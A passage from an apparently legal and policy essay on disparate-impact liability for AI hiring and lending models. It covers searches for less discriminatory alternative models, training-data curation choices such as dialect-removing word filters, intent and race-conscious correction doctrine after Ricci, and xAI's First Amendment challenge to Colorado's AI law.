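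The best practical test of the idea involved Upstart, an online lender that let an outside monitor examine its model. The monitor tried different combinations of the model's inputs and settings, and found several versions with smaller racial gaps in approval. To decide whether they performed well enough, it measured how much the original model's performance score varied by chance, and used two bands, 10 and 20 points either side of the average. One alternative fell within the narrower band. Another reduced the gaps further but fell only within the wider one. Upstart said the proposed alternative would reduce accuracy too much and declined the monitor's approach. The search had taken almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model in the meantime.

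Black and colleagues take this as a reason to require companies to search for fairer models from the start. It also shows that the parties can still disagree about what counts as equal performance after a fairer model is found.

The proposal is harder to apply to general-purpose models for two reasons. The claim that searching is inexpensive rests partly on the "relatively simple models" that lenders and employers have commonly used, which a company can retrain many times, whereas training a large language model once may cost millions of dollars. A large language model is also used for many more tasks, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that every extra performance requirement reduces the number of equivalent models. A change that doesn't affect how the model ranks nurses might make it worse at programming, and the developer will say that its business depends on both.

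### Why a better score is not enough

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) accept that fairer models often exist but identify several difficulties in proving it. (Barocas also co-proposed the duty to search.) The first difficulty arises because a company chooses a model using the data it has before deployment, while a plaintiff may also know, by the time of a lawsuit, who actually applied. Laufer and colleagues prove that, if no two applicants are identical, some decision rule has perfect accuracy on the pre-deployment data and no disparity among the actual applicants.

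The proof uses a contrived rule that selects every successful person in the old data and everybody in the new data. No court would accept that rule, but a flexible enough model can memorise its data in a similar way, and its scores would not show that it had. A court cannot detect this by testing the model on fresh data, because both sides have already seen all the data.

Their definition therefore depends on a forecast. A model h′ is a less discriminatory alternative to the original model h⁰ if one can reasonably project that:

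1. h′ will be at least as accurate as h⁰, and
2. the gap between groups' selection rates will be significantly smaller under h′.

Whether an alternative is reasonable depends partly on how complex it is. A plaintiff who proposes replacing a simple formula with a complex neural network can expect doubts about whether the network's advantage will last.

Companies often object that accuracy and equal selection rates inevitably conflict. Laufer and colleagues work out when they do. They define a model's utility U as the share of good candidates it selects, minus λ times the share of poor candidates it selects, where λ sets how costly the second kind of mistake is. If group 1 has the larger share of good candidates, a model with no disparity and at least the same utility exists whenever U is no higher than

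U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and poor candidates, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of good candidates in each group.

Suppose λ is 1, and 60% of 400 people in group A and 45% of 200 people in group B would do a job well. That makes 330 good candidates and 270 poor ones. A perfect model would select 60% of A and 45% of B. Equalising these rates with the least loss of utility means selecting another 30 people from B who would do the job badly, which is 11% of all the poor candidates. U* is therefore 0.89. The ranking tool in the earlier validation example passed 60% of good workers and 30% of poor ones, for a utility of 0.30. Because this is so far below U*, the employer can't use the conflict between accuracy and equality as an excuse.

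The result shows only that a fairer set of decisions exists, because it assumes someone knows in advance who will do well. Finding a real model that makes those decisions is much harder. Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether any fairer alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But a company with full information could efficiently get very close to the least discriminatory model, so the difficulty matters little if trivial improvements don't count under the law.

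Their experiments were more modest. They retrained standard models on two public datasets, picked whichever of 100 versions had the smallest gap, and tested it on new data. On census data about incomes, one kind of model reduced the gap by about 1 percentage point and slightly increased utility. Another reduced the gap by 1.7 points but lost 1.9 points of utility. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records, no reduction in the gap was statistically significant. The version picked there was also the fairest on new data about 1% of the time, roughly the rate expected from picking at random.

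This affects what counts as a refusal. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected model could be evidence that a company knew of a fairer option and turned it down. Laufer and colleagues answer that a company searching in good faith often passes over a model that later proves fairer. A court can take both points into account by asking what the company's tests showed when it made the choice. The company would have difficulty explaining why it rejected a model that already looked equally good and clearly fairer.

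### Searching every model of one kind

Laufer and colleagues tried models at random. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, search systematically for the linear model with the smallest disparity. A linear model adds up weighted facts about an applicant and approves those above a cutoff. Their search solves this problem:

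minimise Δ(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂

Δ(f) is the disparity under model f. FNR is the share of applicants who would repay that the model rejects, and FPR is the share of applicants who would default that it approves. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the lender's current rates, and the two ε terms are the tolerances the law allows. Limiting both error rates is stricter than matching overall accuracy, which makes sense because a lender may lose far more on a default than on rejecting someone who would have repaid.

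The program either finds a fairer linear model or, if it runs to completion, proves that none exists for that dataset. Such a proof would be useful to a defendant, who otherwise has to argue that a search found nothing. Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three datasets and found a fairer model in every one. In 15 of the audits, the disparity was also smaller on new data. The table gives two examples that start from simple statistical models. Disparity here is the gap between groups in the share of creditworthy people rejected.

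| Dataset | Disparity, original → alternative | FNR, original → alternative | FPR, original → alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data, used in the search | 13.9% → 3.3% | 52.3% → 50.9% | 9.6% → 8.6% |
| FICO credit data, new records | 10.2% → 2.3% | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit data, used in the search | 12.3% → 0.0% | 36.2% → 0.0% | 30.5% → 28.8% |
| German credit data, new records | 6.9% → 4.7% | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |

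On the new records, the reductions in disparity held up better than the business results. In all 12 audits of these two credit datasets, the alternative approved a larger share of future defaulters than the original model. For the FICO data in the table, the increase was one point, which a court might tolerate. For the German data, the share nearly doubled, and no lender would call that equally effective. A plaintiff's expert who reported only the scores from the search would have badly overstated the case.

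### How close is close enough, and when to stop

Lenders have the most experience with these searches, but they do not agree on a standard. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports that some build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance. According to Upturn, a research group that co-wrote the study, 35 interviews showed that search methods vary widely. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists other tolerances. Some institutions accept an alternative whose performance falls within the statistical uncertainty of the current model's, while others accept one that performs somewhat worse than the current model but better than a version they used before.

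Hays and colleagues address the complaint that a search for something better could go on forever. Under their rule, a company may stop when the expected benefit of one more model no longer covers its cost:

b × E[U_t − U_(t+1)] ≤ c

U_t is the disparity of the best model after t tries, b is the value placed on reducing disparity by one unit, and c is the cost of training another model. The company doesn't know the expected improvement, but it can calculate an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. On credit and housing data, the improvement from each new model after about the sixtieth was only hundredths of a percent.

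That finding covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. FairPlay, a company that searches for fairer lending models, found no suitable alternatives in 100 searches but found some in 300, according to a news report that Black and colleagues cite. The formula also requires a court or company to choose b, which is the hardest part. If c is the cost of training a whole language model, even a large b could justify stopping after one or two models.

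Another approach is to test directly whether any alternative exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a statistical test that starts from the assumption that there is none and checks the data for evidence against it. An alternative must be at least as accurate for each group separately, so a model that helped one group by making more mistakes about the other would not qualify. With little data, the test will usually fail to find an alternative even if one exists. A court that relied on it would in effect leave the burden of proof with the applicants.

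### Changing the data

Both Laufer and colleagues and Gillis and colleagues hold the training data fixed. Supporting a claim about curation requires an ablation that changes only the data. Black and colleagues include data collection and preparation among the stages where a developer should look for alternatives, but they report no measured effects for language models. Researchers do not appear to have trained a large language model with and without any of the changes below and then had both versions rank job applicants, so the evidence comes from smaller models and other tasks.

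The simplest change is to reweight examples the developer already has. A method that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012 gives each example a weight based on its group g and outcome y:

weight = P(g) × P(y) / P(g and y)

Suppose a vendor trains its tool on records in which supervisors rated 240 of 400 workers in group A as good, and 80 of 200 in group B. Reweighting would give each worker rated good in group B a weight of (1/3 × 320/600) ÷ (80/600), or 1.33, and each worker rated good in group A a weight of 0.89. Once all the records are weighted this way, both groups have the same share of workers rated good, 53%. Reweighting helps if the supervisors were unfair, but it can make the tool less accurate if their ratings were accurate.

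That formula needs an outcome for each person, which web pages don't have. For web text, a developer can only sample some sources more often. By Deas and colleagues' counts, sampling the remaining pages labelled African American English about 1.6 times as often would restore the share such pages had before the C4 word list was applied. It would not restore the content of the removed pages, because the remaining pages contain none of the listed words.

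Collecting more text deals with that problem more directly, by reducing the errors a model makes because it has seen too few examples from a group. Black and colleagues point to facial-analysis systems that were less accurate on darker-skinned faces because the training images included too few of them. They also point to techniques for choosing the new examples that would most reduce a disparity. If new data makes the model more accurate overall, that gain can offset the cost of collecting it. For the dialect, a developer would need transcripts of conversation or other everyday writing, with permission to use them. Only this one of the five changes addresses the choice of sources, which Deas and colleagues suspected mattered more than the filters. More data will not correct an unfair standard, though, such as that of graders who mark down dialect.

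In counterfactual augmentation, the developer copies an example, changes only the detail that signals a group, and keeps the correct answer the same. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues tried this in 2018 with programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The programs scored an average of 21.1 points higher on a standard accuracy measure when linking "he" or "she" to a job that fitted the stereotype than to one that didn't. Training on copies with the genders swapped, together with a correction to how the programs represented words, removed the difference without significantly hurting performance on ordinary tests. Rewriting a paragraph in another dialect is harder than swapping a name or pronoun, and a program that does it badly would train the model on a caricature of the dialect. Swapping names alone would probably do little for applicants disadvantaged by their dialect.

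A developer can also use attribution methods to find the training examples that contribute most to a disparity, and remove them. Saachi Jain and colleagues did this with image classifiers in 2024, and improved accuracy for the groups on which the classifiers had done worst. This is harder with language models, for the same reasons that influence estimates are unreliable as proof of causation. A model that has seen too little of a dialect also needs more examples of it, so removing data is the wrong fix. Removal would make more sense for pages that mock the dialect's speakers, provided someone checked that the method wasn't flagging pages just for mentioning them.

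The fifth change is to replace the word list with a classifier that reads context. It can keep a conversation in which friends swear affectionately and remove a threat that contains no listed word. It can also be worse than the list. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human annotators were significantly less likely to call such a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. The developer would therefore need to give annotators that information and compare how often the classifier removes harmless text in each dialect. Running the classifier over billions of pages also costs more than matching words, though developers already limit such costs by training small classifiers to imitate a large one.

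### Later training as a cheaper alternative

Applicants could also propose that the developer keep the word list and correct its effects in post-training, which uses far less data than pretraining. A vendor could do the same with a model it had licensed rather than trained. This would remove most of the cost objection, and it might be the easiest alternative to test before trial.

The evidence is mixed on whether instructions or training on human preferences can make a model less discriminatory. In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 2 model to make hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Adding instructions, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal, greatly reduced the differences in how the model treated people by race and gender. Those tests stated each person's demographic group or implied it through a name.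 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested dialect by giving language models the same content in African American English and in standard English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Training on human preferences had made the models' explicit statements about Black people more favorable but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

A developer that relies on post-training should test the resulting model with dialect, not just names. If the model handles a dialect poorly because its training data included too little of it, post-training may also require a good deal of new text, which reduces its cost advantage.

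### Three versions of the same model

Suppose the developer in the invented case trains the model three times, once with the original word list as the filter, once with no filter, and once with a classifier that takes context into account. The developer uses the same post-training each time. The three versions predict job performance equally well. The numbers are again invented.

| Filter | Impact ratio | Group B applicants passed, of 200 | Abusive outputs |
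|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.70 | 70 | 1.0% |
| None | 0.82 | 82 | 4.0% |
| Context-reading classifier | 0.81 | 81 | 1.1% |

The unfiltered model has the smallest disparity but probably fails as an alternative, because it produces four times as much abuse as the filtered model. The filter is meant to limit abuse, and under any of the courts' formulas an alternative must serve that purpose. With 10,000 test prompts, the unfiltered model would produce about 400 abusive outputs and the filtered model about 100, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

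This conclusion depends on whose need the court considers. If the court looks only at the employer's need for an accurate ranking, all three versions meet it equally well. The applicants could then argue that the unfiltered model is an adequate alternative for this employer, and that the developer's other customers can keep using the filtered one. The developer would reply by citing the cost of maintaining two models.

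The context-reading classifier recovers 11 of the 12 passes that group B lost to the word list, but it results in one more abusive output per 1,000. A court that insisted on strictly equal performance could reject the classifier over this difference, even though the difference is hard to detect. The developer would need to test each version on about 80,000 prompts before a gap of that size would typically reach statistical significance.

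The lenders' tolerances give different answers. Under a margin of two percentage points, the classifier would easily qualify, but so would a model with 3.0% abusive outputs, three times the original rate. That margin suits measures of overall accuracy but is far too loose for rare harms. If the tolerance is instead the uncertainty in the original model's score, the answer depends on how many prompts are tested. With 10,000 prompts, the 95% range around 1.0% runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, and the classifier qualifies. With 100,000 prompts, the range is 0.94% to 1.06%, and it doesn't, so a developer could defeat the alternative just by testing more. It would be better to ask whether an extra abusive output per 1,000 would matter to customers. A developer would have difficulty arguing that it would if it had willingly sold an earlier model with a rate of 2%.

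The cost of retraining is the more serious objection. Suppose a new training run costs $10 million. If the court counts only this employer's applicants, 11 more people would pass, at about $900,000 each. If employers use tools built on the model to rank a million applicants from the group every year, and the effect is the same everywhere, 55,000 more would pass in the first year, at about $180 each. In a suit against the developer, the EEOC's old principle that reasonable expense rises with the size of the impact would favor the second calculation. The first seems fairer in a suit against a single employer, which couldn't retrain the model anyway.

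Developers regularly replace their models, and switching to a better filter at that point adds only the expense of running it. The applicants would have a much stronger case if the developer saw these results and still used the word list for its next model.

### Whether an untested alternative was available

The developer in this example knows the results because it paid for all three training runs. Normally it would have trained only the first version, and the question is whether the third was "available" at that time.

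A context-reading classifier was in one sense an available alternative, if such classifiers were already in common use and the developer could have run one. But the developer did not know how the classifier would affect the ranking of job applicants. *Adams* supports a developer that had no working alternative ready at the time, but it does not clearly cover a developer that had the tool and had not tested its effects.

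Laufer and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with two models that look identical before deployment. The company picks one arbitrarily, and later data shows that the other would have been fairer. Judging the company by the later data would punish it for something it could not have known, but ignoring that data would let it keep using the less fair model. They do not resolve this problem.

A court could resolve this by treating past and future decisions separately. For past decisions, it would ask what the developer could reasonably have projected beforehand. The developer could have trained a few pairs of small models instead of full-sized ones, or counted how much harmless dialect text each filter removed. Either check would have cost little and might have given a clear warning, so a developer that skipped both would have a weak argument that the alternative was unknown. For future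 decisions, the alternative becomes available once anyone has shown that it works, and continuing to use the word list after that looks like a refusal to adopt it. Black and colleagues similarly propose that a company that had followed best practices would not be liable for having missed an alternative, but would have to adopt one that a plaintiff later identified.

That showing is very difficult to make under current law. Courts reject alternatives that are merely speculative, and the developer has little reason to pay for the training run that would settle the question, since the results could help the applicants. A court could partly solve this problem by accepting small-scale experiments as enough to shift the burden to the developer, but Title VII's text offers little support for doing so.

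## Intent: deliberate data choices and race-conscious corrections

A developer that learns its word list lowers one group's rankings faces legal risk whatever it does next. Applicants from that group may accuse it of wanting to harm them if it keeps the list, and other applicants may accuse it of discriminating by race if it changes the data to help that group.

Both accusations allege disparate treatment, which is more dangerous for a defendant than disparate impact. Title VII expressly rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination, and a successful plaintiff can recover more. The federal retreat from disparate impact also leaves these claims intact.

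### Knowing about harm and wanting it

The standard definition of discriminatory intent comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran, regardless of score. About 47% of the state's adult men were veterans, compared with 0.8% of its women. In each of 50 sample lists of candidates, at least one woman had lost her place to a veteran with a lower score. Helen Feeney, who had competed for these jobs, argued that this result was so inevitable that legislators must have intended it.

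The Court agreed that the legislators must have known how the law would affect women. But it held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its harm to a group. An inevitable effect can support a strong inference of intent, but here the law's history suggested that legislators wanted to reward veterans, and the preference also disadvantaged nearly 1.9 million men. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that a legislature can want both to help one group and to hold back another. Because the law's effects fell so heavily on women, he would have made the state prove that sex played no part.

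*Feeney* interpreted the Constitution, but courts ask much the same question under the discrimination statutes. Judge Lin asked it in *Mobley* when she dismissed the intentional discrimination claims against Workday.

### What a developer knew and wanted

A developer that never measured its filter's effect could hardly have chosen the filter because of that effect, so applicants would have only a disparate-impact claim. Failing to measure the effect is not in itself intent, although messages showing that managers expected a bad result and cancelled the test would help a plaintiff prove intent.

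A developer who measured the effect and did nothing is in much the same position as Massachusetts. The developer may even be safer, because a filter's effect on rankings is far less certain than the effect of putting every veteran first. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives the example of Amazon, which found in 2015 that a résumé-screening program it had built but not used was penalising women. If Amazon had used the program anyway, its knowledge would not have amounted to intent, but it would have weakened Amazon's defence to a disparate-impact claim, because fixing the program was an obvious alternative.

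A developer's knowledge of a disparity is stronger evidence of intent if the developer could have reduced the disparity without any drawback. The Office of Legal Counsel, despite its narrow view of disparate impact, accepts that refusing such an alternative makes it more likely that a company wanted the disparity. In the invented comparison of three filters, the classifier that read context restored nearly all the passages that group B had lost, with barely any more abusive output. A developer who saw those results and kept the word list for its next model without giving a reason would invite suspicion. But if it could point to a real drawback, even a debatable one, the office would not infer intent.

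A developer covered by the statute who chose the filter to lower the group's rankings has committed disparate treatment, even if the word list contains no reference to race. Also wanting to reduce obscenity would not excuse the developer, because under Title VII race need only be a motivating factor.

It is hard to prove which effect the developer wanted. Suppose its managers remove pages written in a dialect because they think the dialect looks unprofessional. Wanting less of that text is not quite the same as wanting employers to reject the people who speak that way, though a jury might infer the second from the first. Choices about values raise the same problem. A developer that gives extra weight to patriotic writing, knowing that the model will rank members of one religion lower, acts in spite of that effect. It acts because of the effect if it adds text calling those members untrustworthy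 in order to make the model rank them lower.

Several people may also share responsibility for one filter. The C4 list began as a way to clean up search suggestions, so its compilers' motives are little evidence of why a developer later used it to filter training data. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* asks whether the relevant intent belongs to the people whose decisions the data records, the developers who select the data, or the users of the finished system. For a curation claim, the most sensible answer is whoever chose or approved the filter for that model.

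Intentional discrimination doesn't make a developer an employer under Title VII. A plaintiff alleging race discrimination might instead sue under Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era law on discrimination in contracts. Section 1981 requires intent but can apply to defendants who are not employers.

### The New Haven firefighters

The opposite accusation, that a correction is itself discrimination, depends heavily on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2009). The case concerned promotion exams that 118 firefighters took in New Haven, Connecticut. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both Black and Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant's exam, 58.1% of white, 31.6% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. The city had to choose from the top scorers, so it could not have considered any Black candidate for the open positions. It threw out the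 results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, then sued.

In Ricci v. DeStefano, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters, holding that New Haven had discarded their promotion exam results because of race, however good its motives. An employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The pass rates alone were not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

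A federal appeals court later explained that this standard requires more than speculation or fear of a lawsuit, but less than the proof a plaintiff would need to win. An employer that discovered an impact ratio of 0.70 in its ranking tool could not discard the rankings for that reason alone. It would have a better case for discarding them if it had also tested an equally accurate tool with a smaller gap.

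The Court distinguished changing a test's results from designing the test. It said Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before administering a test or practice, how to make it fair to people of all races.

New Haven's exams are a useful comparison for training data. The testing company based its questions on interviews and questionnaires with officers already in the jobs. At every stage it deliberately oversampled minority firefighters so that the answers would not unintentionally favor white candidates. The Court described this race-conscious decision about the data behind a test as part of a careful process that was "open and fair". Nobody had challenged the oversampling, so the Court did not rule on it. Still, the passage is hard to reconcile with a rule that any attention to race in preparing data is discrimination.

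### The ban on adjusting scores

In 1991 Congress prohibited "race norming", the practice of ranking test-takers only against others of their own race. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011), makes it unlawful to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

The Court applied the ban broadly in *Ricci*. New Haven weighted its written exam at 60% and its oral exam at 40%, and the city argued that a 30/70 split would have let it consider some Black candidates. The Court answered that changing the formula might well have broken the ban, and that rounding scores into bands to make minority candidates' results look higher would have been unlawful.

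A hiring tool's score is probably the result of an employment test. A vendor that added five points to every group B score, or passed group B applicants at 55 and everyone else at 60, would violate the ban. By contrast, a vendor that trains a new model on different data before anyone applies has no results to alter, and it uses the same model and cutoff for everyone. If the vendor instead scored the applicants, disliked the racial pattern, retrained the model and scored the same people again, its position would be much closer to New Haven's.

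Giving the model each applicant's race is legally riskier than using race only during development. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) considers a program that predicts who will succeed as a captain and uses race to offset the disparity a race-blind version would produce. The article finds no clear answer on whether this is legal. The ban on racial discrimination is a serious obstacle because two applicants with otherwise identical records could receive different scores because of race.

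### The equal-protection argument

The Equal Protection Clause restricts governments, not private developers, so the constitutional challenge is to the statute, on the ground that it pressures private companies to discriminate. Justice Scalia raised this challenge in *Ricci*, where he predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection". He wrote that an employer who designs its hiring practices to reach a racial quota still discriminates, "just one step up the chain", even if the quota is absent from the final decision.

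The Office of Legal Counsel developed this into the argument of its June 2026 opinion. The government may not classify people by race unless it can pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a method closely fitted to it. It also may not make employers do what it could not do itself. Nearly every hiring practice disadvantages some group, so an employer facing liability for unequal results will track its results by race and adjust its practices to change them. In the office's view, even an adjustment that never mentions race is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

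The office relies on several recent decisions. It cites *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions, for the rule that good intentions do not excuse a racial preference. Its focus on likely intent comes from *Callais*, the Voting Rights Act case. Five weeks after *Callais*, a majority of the Court referred to "our colorblind Constitution" in an unsigned order in *Allen v. Milligan*.

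The claim about neutral adjustments matters most for training data, because most corrections to a dataset would be neutral in form. It also has the weakest support. The office cites Justice Alito's 2024 dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's admissions policy. That dissent is not law, and the refusal left in place a ruling for the school. And in *Inclusive Communities*, the Court allowed housing authorities to pursue diversity with race-neutral tools and said that "mere awareness of race" does not invalidate the effort.

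Even so, Banks and colleagues, who oppose the colorblind reading, think the danger is real. The Voting Rights Act contains perhaps the clearest instruction Congress has ever given to consider racial effects. If that could not justify race-conscious action in *Callais*, they see no obvious reason why other disparate-impact laws would. The Court could strike those laws down or reinterpret them to require intent. Banks and colleagues also warn that courts following *Ricci* could treat an employer as discriminating if it retrained a model on reweighted data to narrow a racial gap.

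The constitutional objection is somewhat weaker for corrections that consider sex, because courts review sex classifications less strictly than racial ones. The statutory limits are no weaker, since the score ban expressly covers sex and the Second Circuit has applied *Ricci* to sex-based measures.

### Whether fair design counts as discrimination

Before the latest decisions, Ho and Xiang (2020) predicted in *Affirmative Algorithms* that courts would treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". The university admissions cases had required schools to consider each applicant individually and had rejected fixed numerical weights for race, and many fairness methods resemble such weights. The Partnership on AI likewise compares an adjustment for race inside an algorithm to a point system.

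Ho and Xiang looked for a justification for race-conscious corrections in government contracting law, where, as Stanford HAI explains, courts have long allowed some explicit racial and gender preferences. That justification now looks narrow. The contracting cases require strong evidence of past discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel would accept only specific, identified instances of intentional discrimination. A developer whose filter harmed a group by accident could document the harm in detail and still not meet the Office's standard.

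Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, rejects the comparison with affirmative action because every model reflects its creators' choices, whereas the comparison assumes that the model was neutral until someone considered race. Correcting a choice that disadvantaged Black applicants takes away nothing that white applicants were entitled to. According to Banks and colleagues, Kim concludes that removing bias in this way involves no racial classification and should not trigger strict scrutiny.

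Kim's argument is persuasive for the word list. The developer had removed the dialect text, and restoring it gives nobody a preference. A white applicant who grew up speaking the dialect would benefit too. The argument is less persuasive for the reweighting formula described earlier, which counted a well-rated worker's record for more in group B than in group A. Those workers are not the applicants and lose no jobs because of the weights, but the formula does assign numbers to people according to their group.

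King and Wang, who practise at an employment law firm, propose a compromise. During development, the program would be limited to models that select women at a rate no lower than their share of the current workforce. The employer would then apply the chosen model to applicants without a target. They argue that this avoids the problems in *Ricci* because the employer settles the method before anyone applies, no particular person has a promotion to lose, and the share of women selected can still turn out lower than before. Scalia's reasoning is the obvious objection because a numerical goal shaped the model. Requiring only equal accuracy for men and women would be easier to defend.

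The scope of *Ricci* also depends on why the timing mattered. One interpretation in *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* is that employers may consider race only while designing and testing a system. Another is that *Ricci* protects the settled expectations of people who have already applied, so a company may correct a system already in use if the change affects only future applicants. The second interpretation fits the Court's concern for firefighters who had studied for months, and it is far more useful to developers, who often discover a disparity only after release.

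Future applicants can still lose out. In the earlier example, removing the filter let 12 more people in group B pass without reducing the number who passed in group A, because the tool passed everyone above a fixed score. If the employer had no more interview places than before, 12 of those who passed would not get an interview, and some might belong to group A. Those group A applicants would have a weaker complaint than the firefighters, because they never had a result under the old model for the developer to take away.

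### How risky each correction is

The table shows the legal risk of four corrections to a hiring tool under current law. If the Supreme Court adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view of neutral adjustments, the middle two would become much riskier.

| Correction | Where race or sex enters | Legal risk | What the grading rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring disparities | The comparison of results | Low | Precedent |
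| Adding missing dialects | Possibly the reason for collecting the text | Low to moderate | Remarks in *Ricci* and scholars' arguments |
| Reweighting by group | The weight of each training example | Moderate to high | Mostly scholars' arguments |
| Altering individual scores | The applicant's own result | Very high | Statute and precedent |

Measuring a disparity is not discrimination under any of these decisions. In *Ricci* the Court said the pass rates compelled New Haven to "take a hard look" at its exams. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that the EEOC's rules push employers into racial analysis, but it accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. The practical risk is that a plaintiff may later obtain the measurements and ask why the developer did nothing.

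Adding a missing dialect to the training data changes which English the model can interpret accurately and keeps the same standard for every applicant. The developer's reason for adding it also matters. A developer that wants the model to interpret applicants' English accurately can test for that, and would have the same reason to add Appalachian or Scottish English. Internal messages about reaching a certain racial mix among those hired would make the project much harder to defend. No court is known to have ruled on such a change to training data.

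Scholars disagree most clearly about reweighting by group. The oversampling in *Ricci* gives the developer some support, as do *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed certain voluntary affirmative action plans under Title VII. The Court has not overruled *Weber* or *Johnson*, but the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later cases have undermined them. A developer could reduce the risk by weighting text by its dialect or source rather than by the author's race. It would have little choice but to do this for web pages, because authors rarely state their race.

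Altering individual scores is the only one of the four that a statute specifically forbids. That ban covers employment, and the federal government has sought a similar adjustment in housing. In June 2022 it sued Meta for intentional discrimination, alleging that Facebook's system showed housing ads for majority-Black zip codes disproportionately to Black users. Meta settled and agreed to add a second program to rebalance who saw the ads. On the Office of Legal Counsel's current reasoning, a remedy that adjusts results to change their racial makeup would need to survive strict scrutiny.

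## Free speech and consumer deception as limits on liability

Two further objections could protect a developer even if the applicants proved all five premises. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, argues in a pending lawsuit that the First Amendment protects the choice of training data from government control because that choice is speech. Under a policy the FTC has proposed, a developer could be deceiving its users if it adjusts its model to avoid unequal effects without telling them.

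### xAI's suit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block a 2024 state law that required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims. xAI says the law forces it to change Grok's answers and to publish statements about bias, regulates business outside Colorado, is too vague to follow, and denies equal protection.

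xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) bases its speech argument on how developers build models. People decide which sources to include in the training data, and later they write example answers and judge which are best. xAI gives a simplified basketball example. After the first stage of training, a model links the Denver player Jokić to basketball with a strength of 0.6 and Oklahoma City's Gilgeous-Alexander with a strength of 0.3, so it names Jokić as the best player. A developer from Oklahoma City then trains it on data that favors Gilgeous-Alexander, which raises his number to 0.9, and the model names him instead. xAI concludes that "every choice" it makes in developing Grok is an expressive act.

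On this view, obeying Colorado's law would mean changing the message. xAI says it might have to reweight its training data, or add the sentence "she worked as an engineer" wherever the data contains "he worked as an engineer". Plaintiffs might propose the same changes as less discriminatory alternatives, so the argument would also threaten ordinary disparate-impact claims.

xAI's evidence is better for later stages of development than for the choice of web text. Its examples of its own editorial judgment come from Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. One tells Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. When xAI describes the first stage of training, it mostly says that developers want varied, high-quality text because models learn better from it, which is a technical reason. It also reads too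 much into differences between models. Asked whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to fill up a car, Grok answered "drive" and three competitors answered "walk". xAI attributes this to an "eco-bias" in the other models, but they may simply have missed the point of the question.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It joined on the equal-protection claim because a federal statute lets the United States intervene in such cases. In its own complaint, the department challenges the law as race-conscious.

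Three days later, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, and Colorado replaced the law in May. xAI must file its motion within 28 days after the state finishes writing rules for the new version. In mid-November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no such motion, and its latest entry was from October 2. No judge has yet ruled on the speech argument.

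### Parades, news feeds and training data

xAI relies heavily on two Supreme Court decisions. *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) arose from a St. Patrick's Day parade. The private organizers refused to let a gay, lesbian and bisexual group march behind its own banner, and Massachusetts courts ordered them to admit it under the state's discrimination law. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. It held that organizers shape a parade's message by choosing who marches, and that the First Amendment protects this choice even if they admit nearly everyone and have no single message.

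*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms remove or demote posts. Justice Kagan's majority opinion treated compiling a feed like Facebook's as expression, even though other people write the posts and algorithms do most of the sorting.

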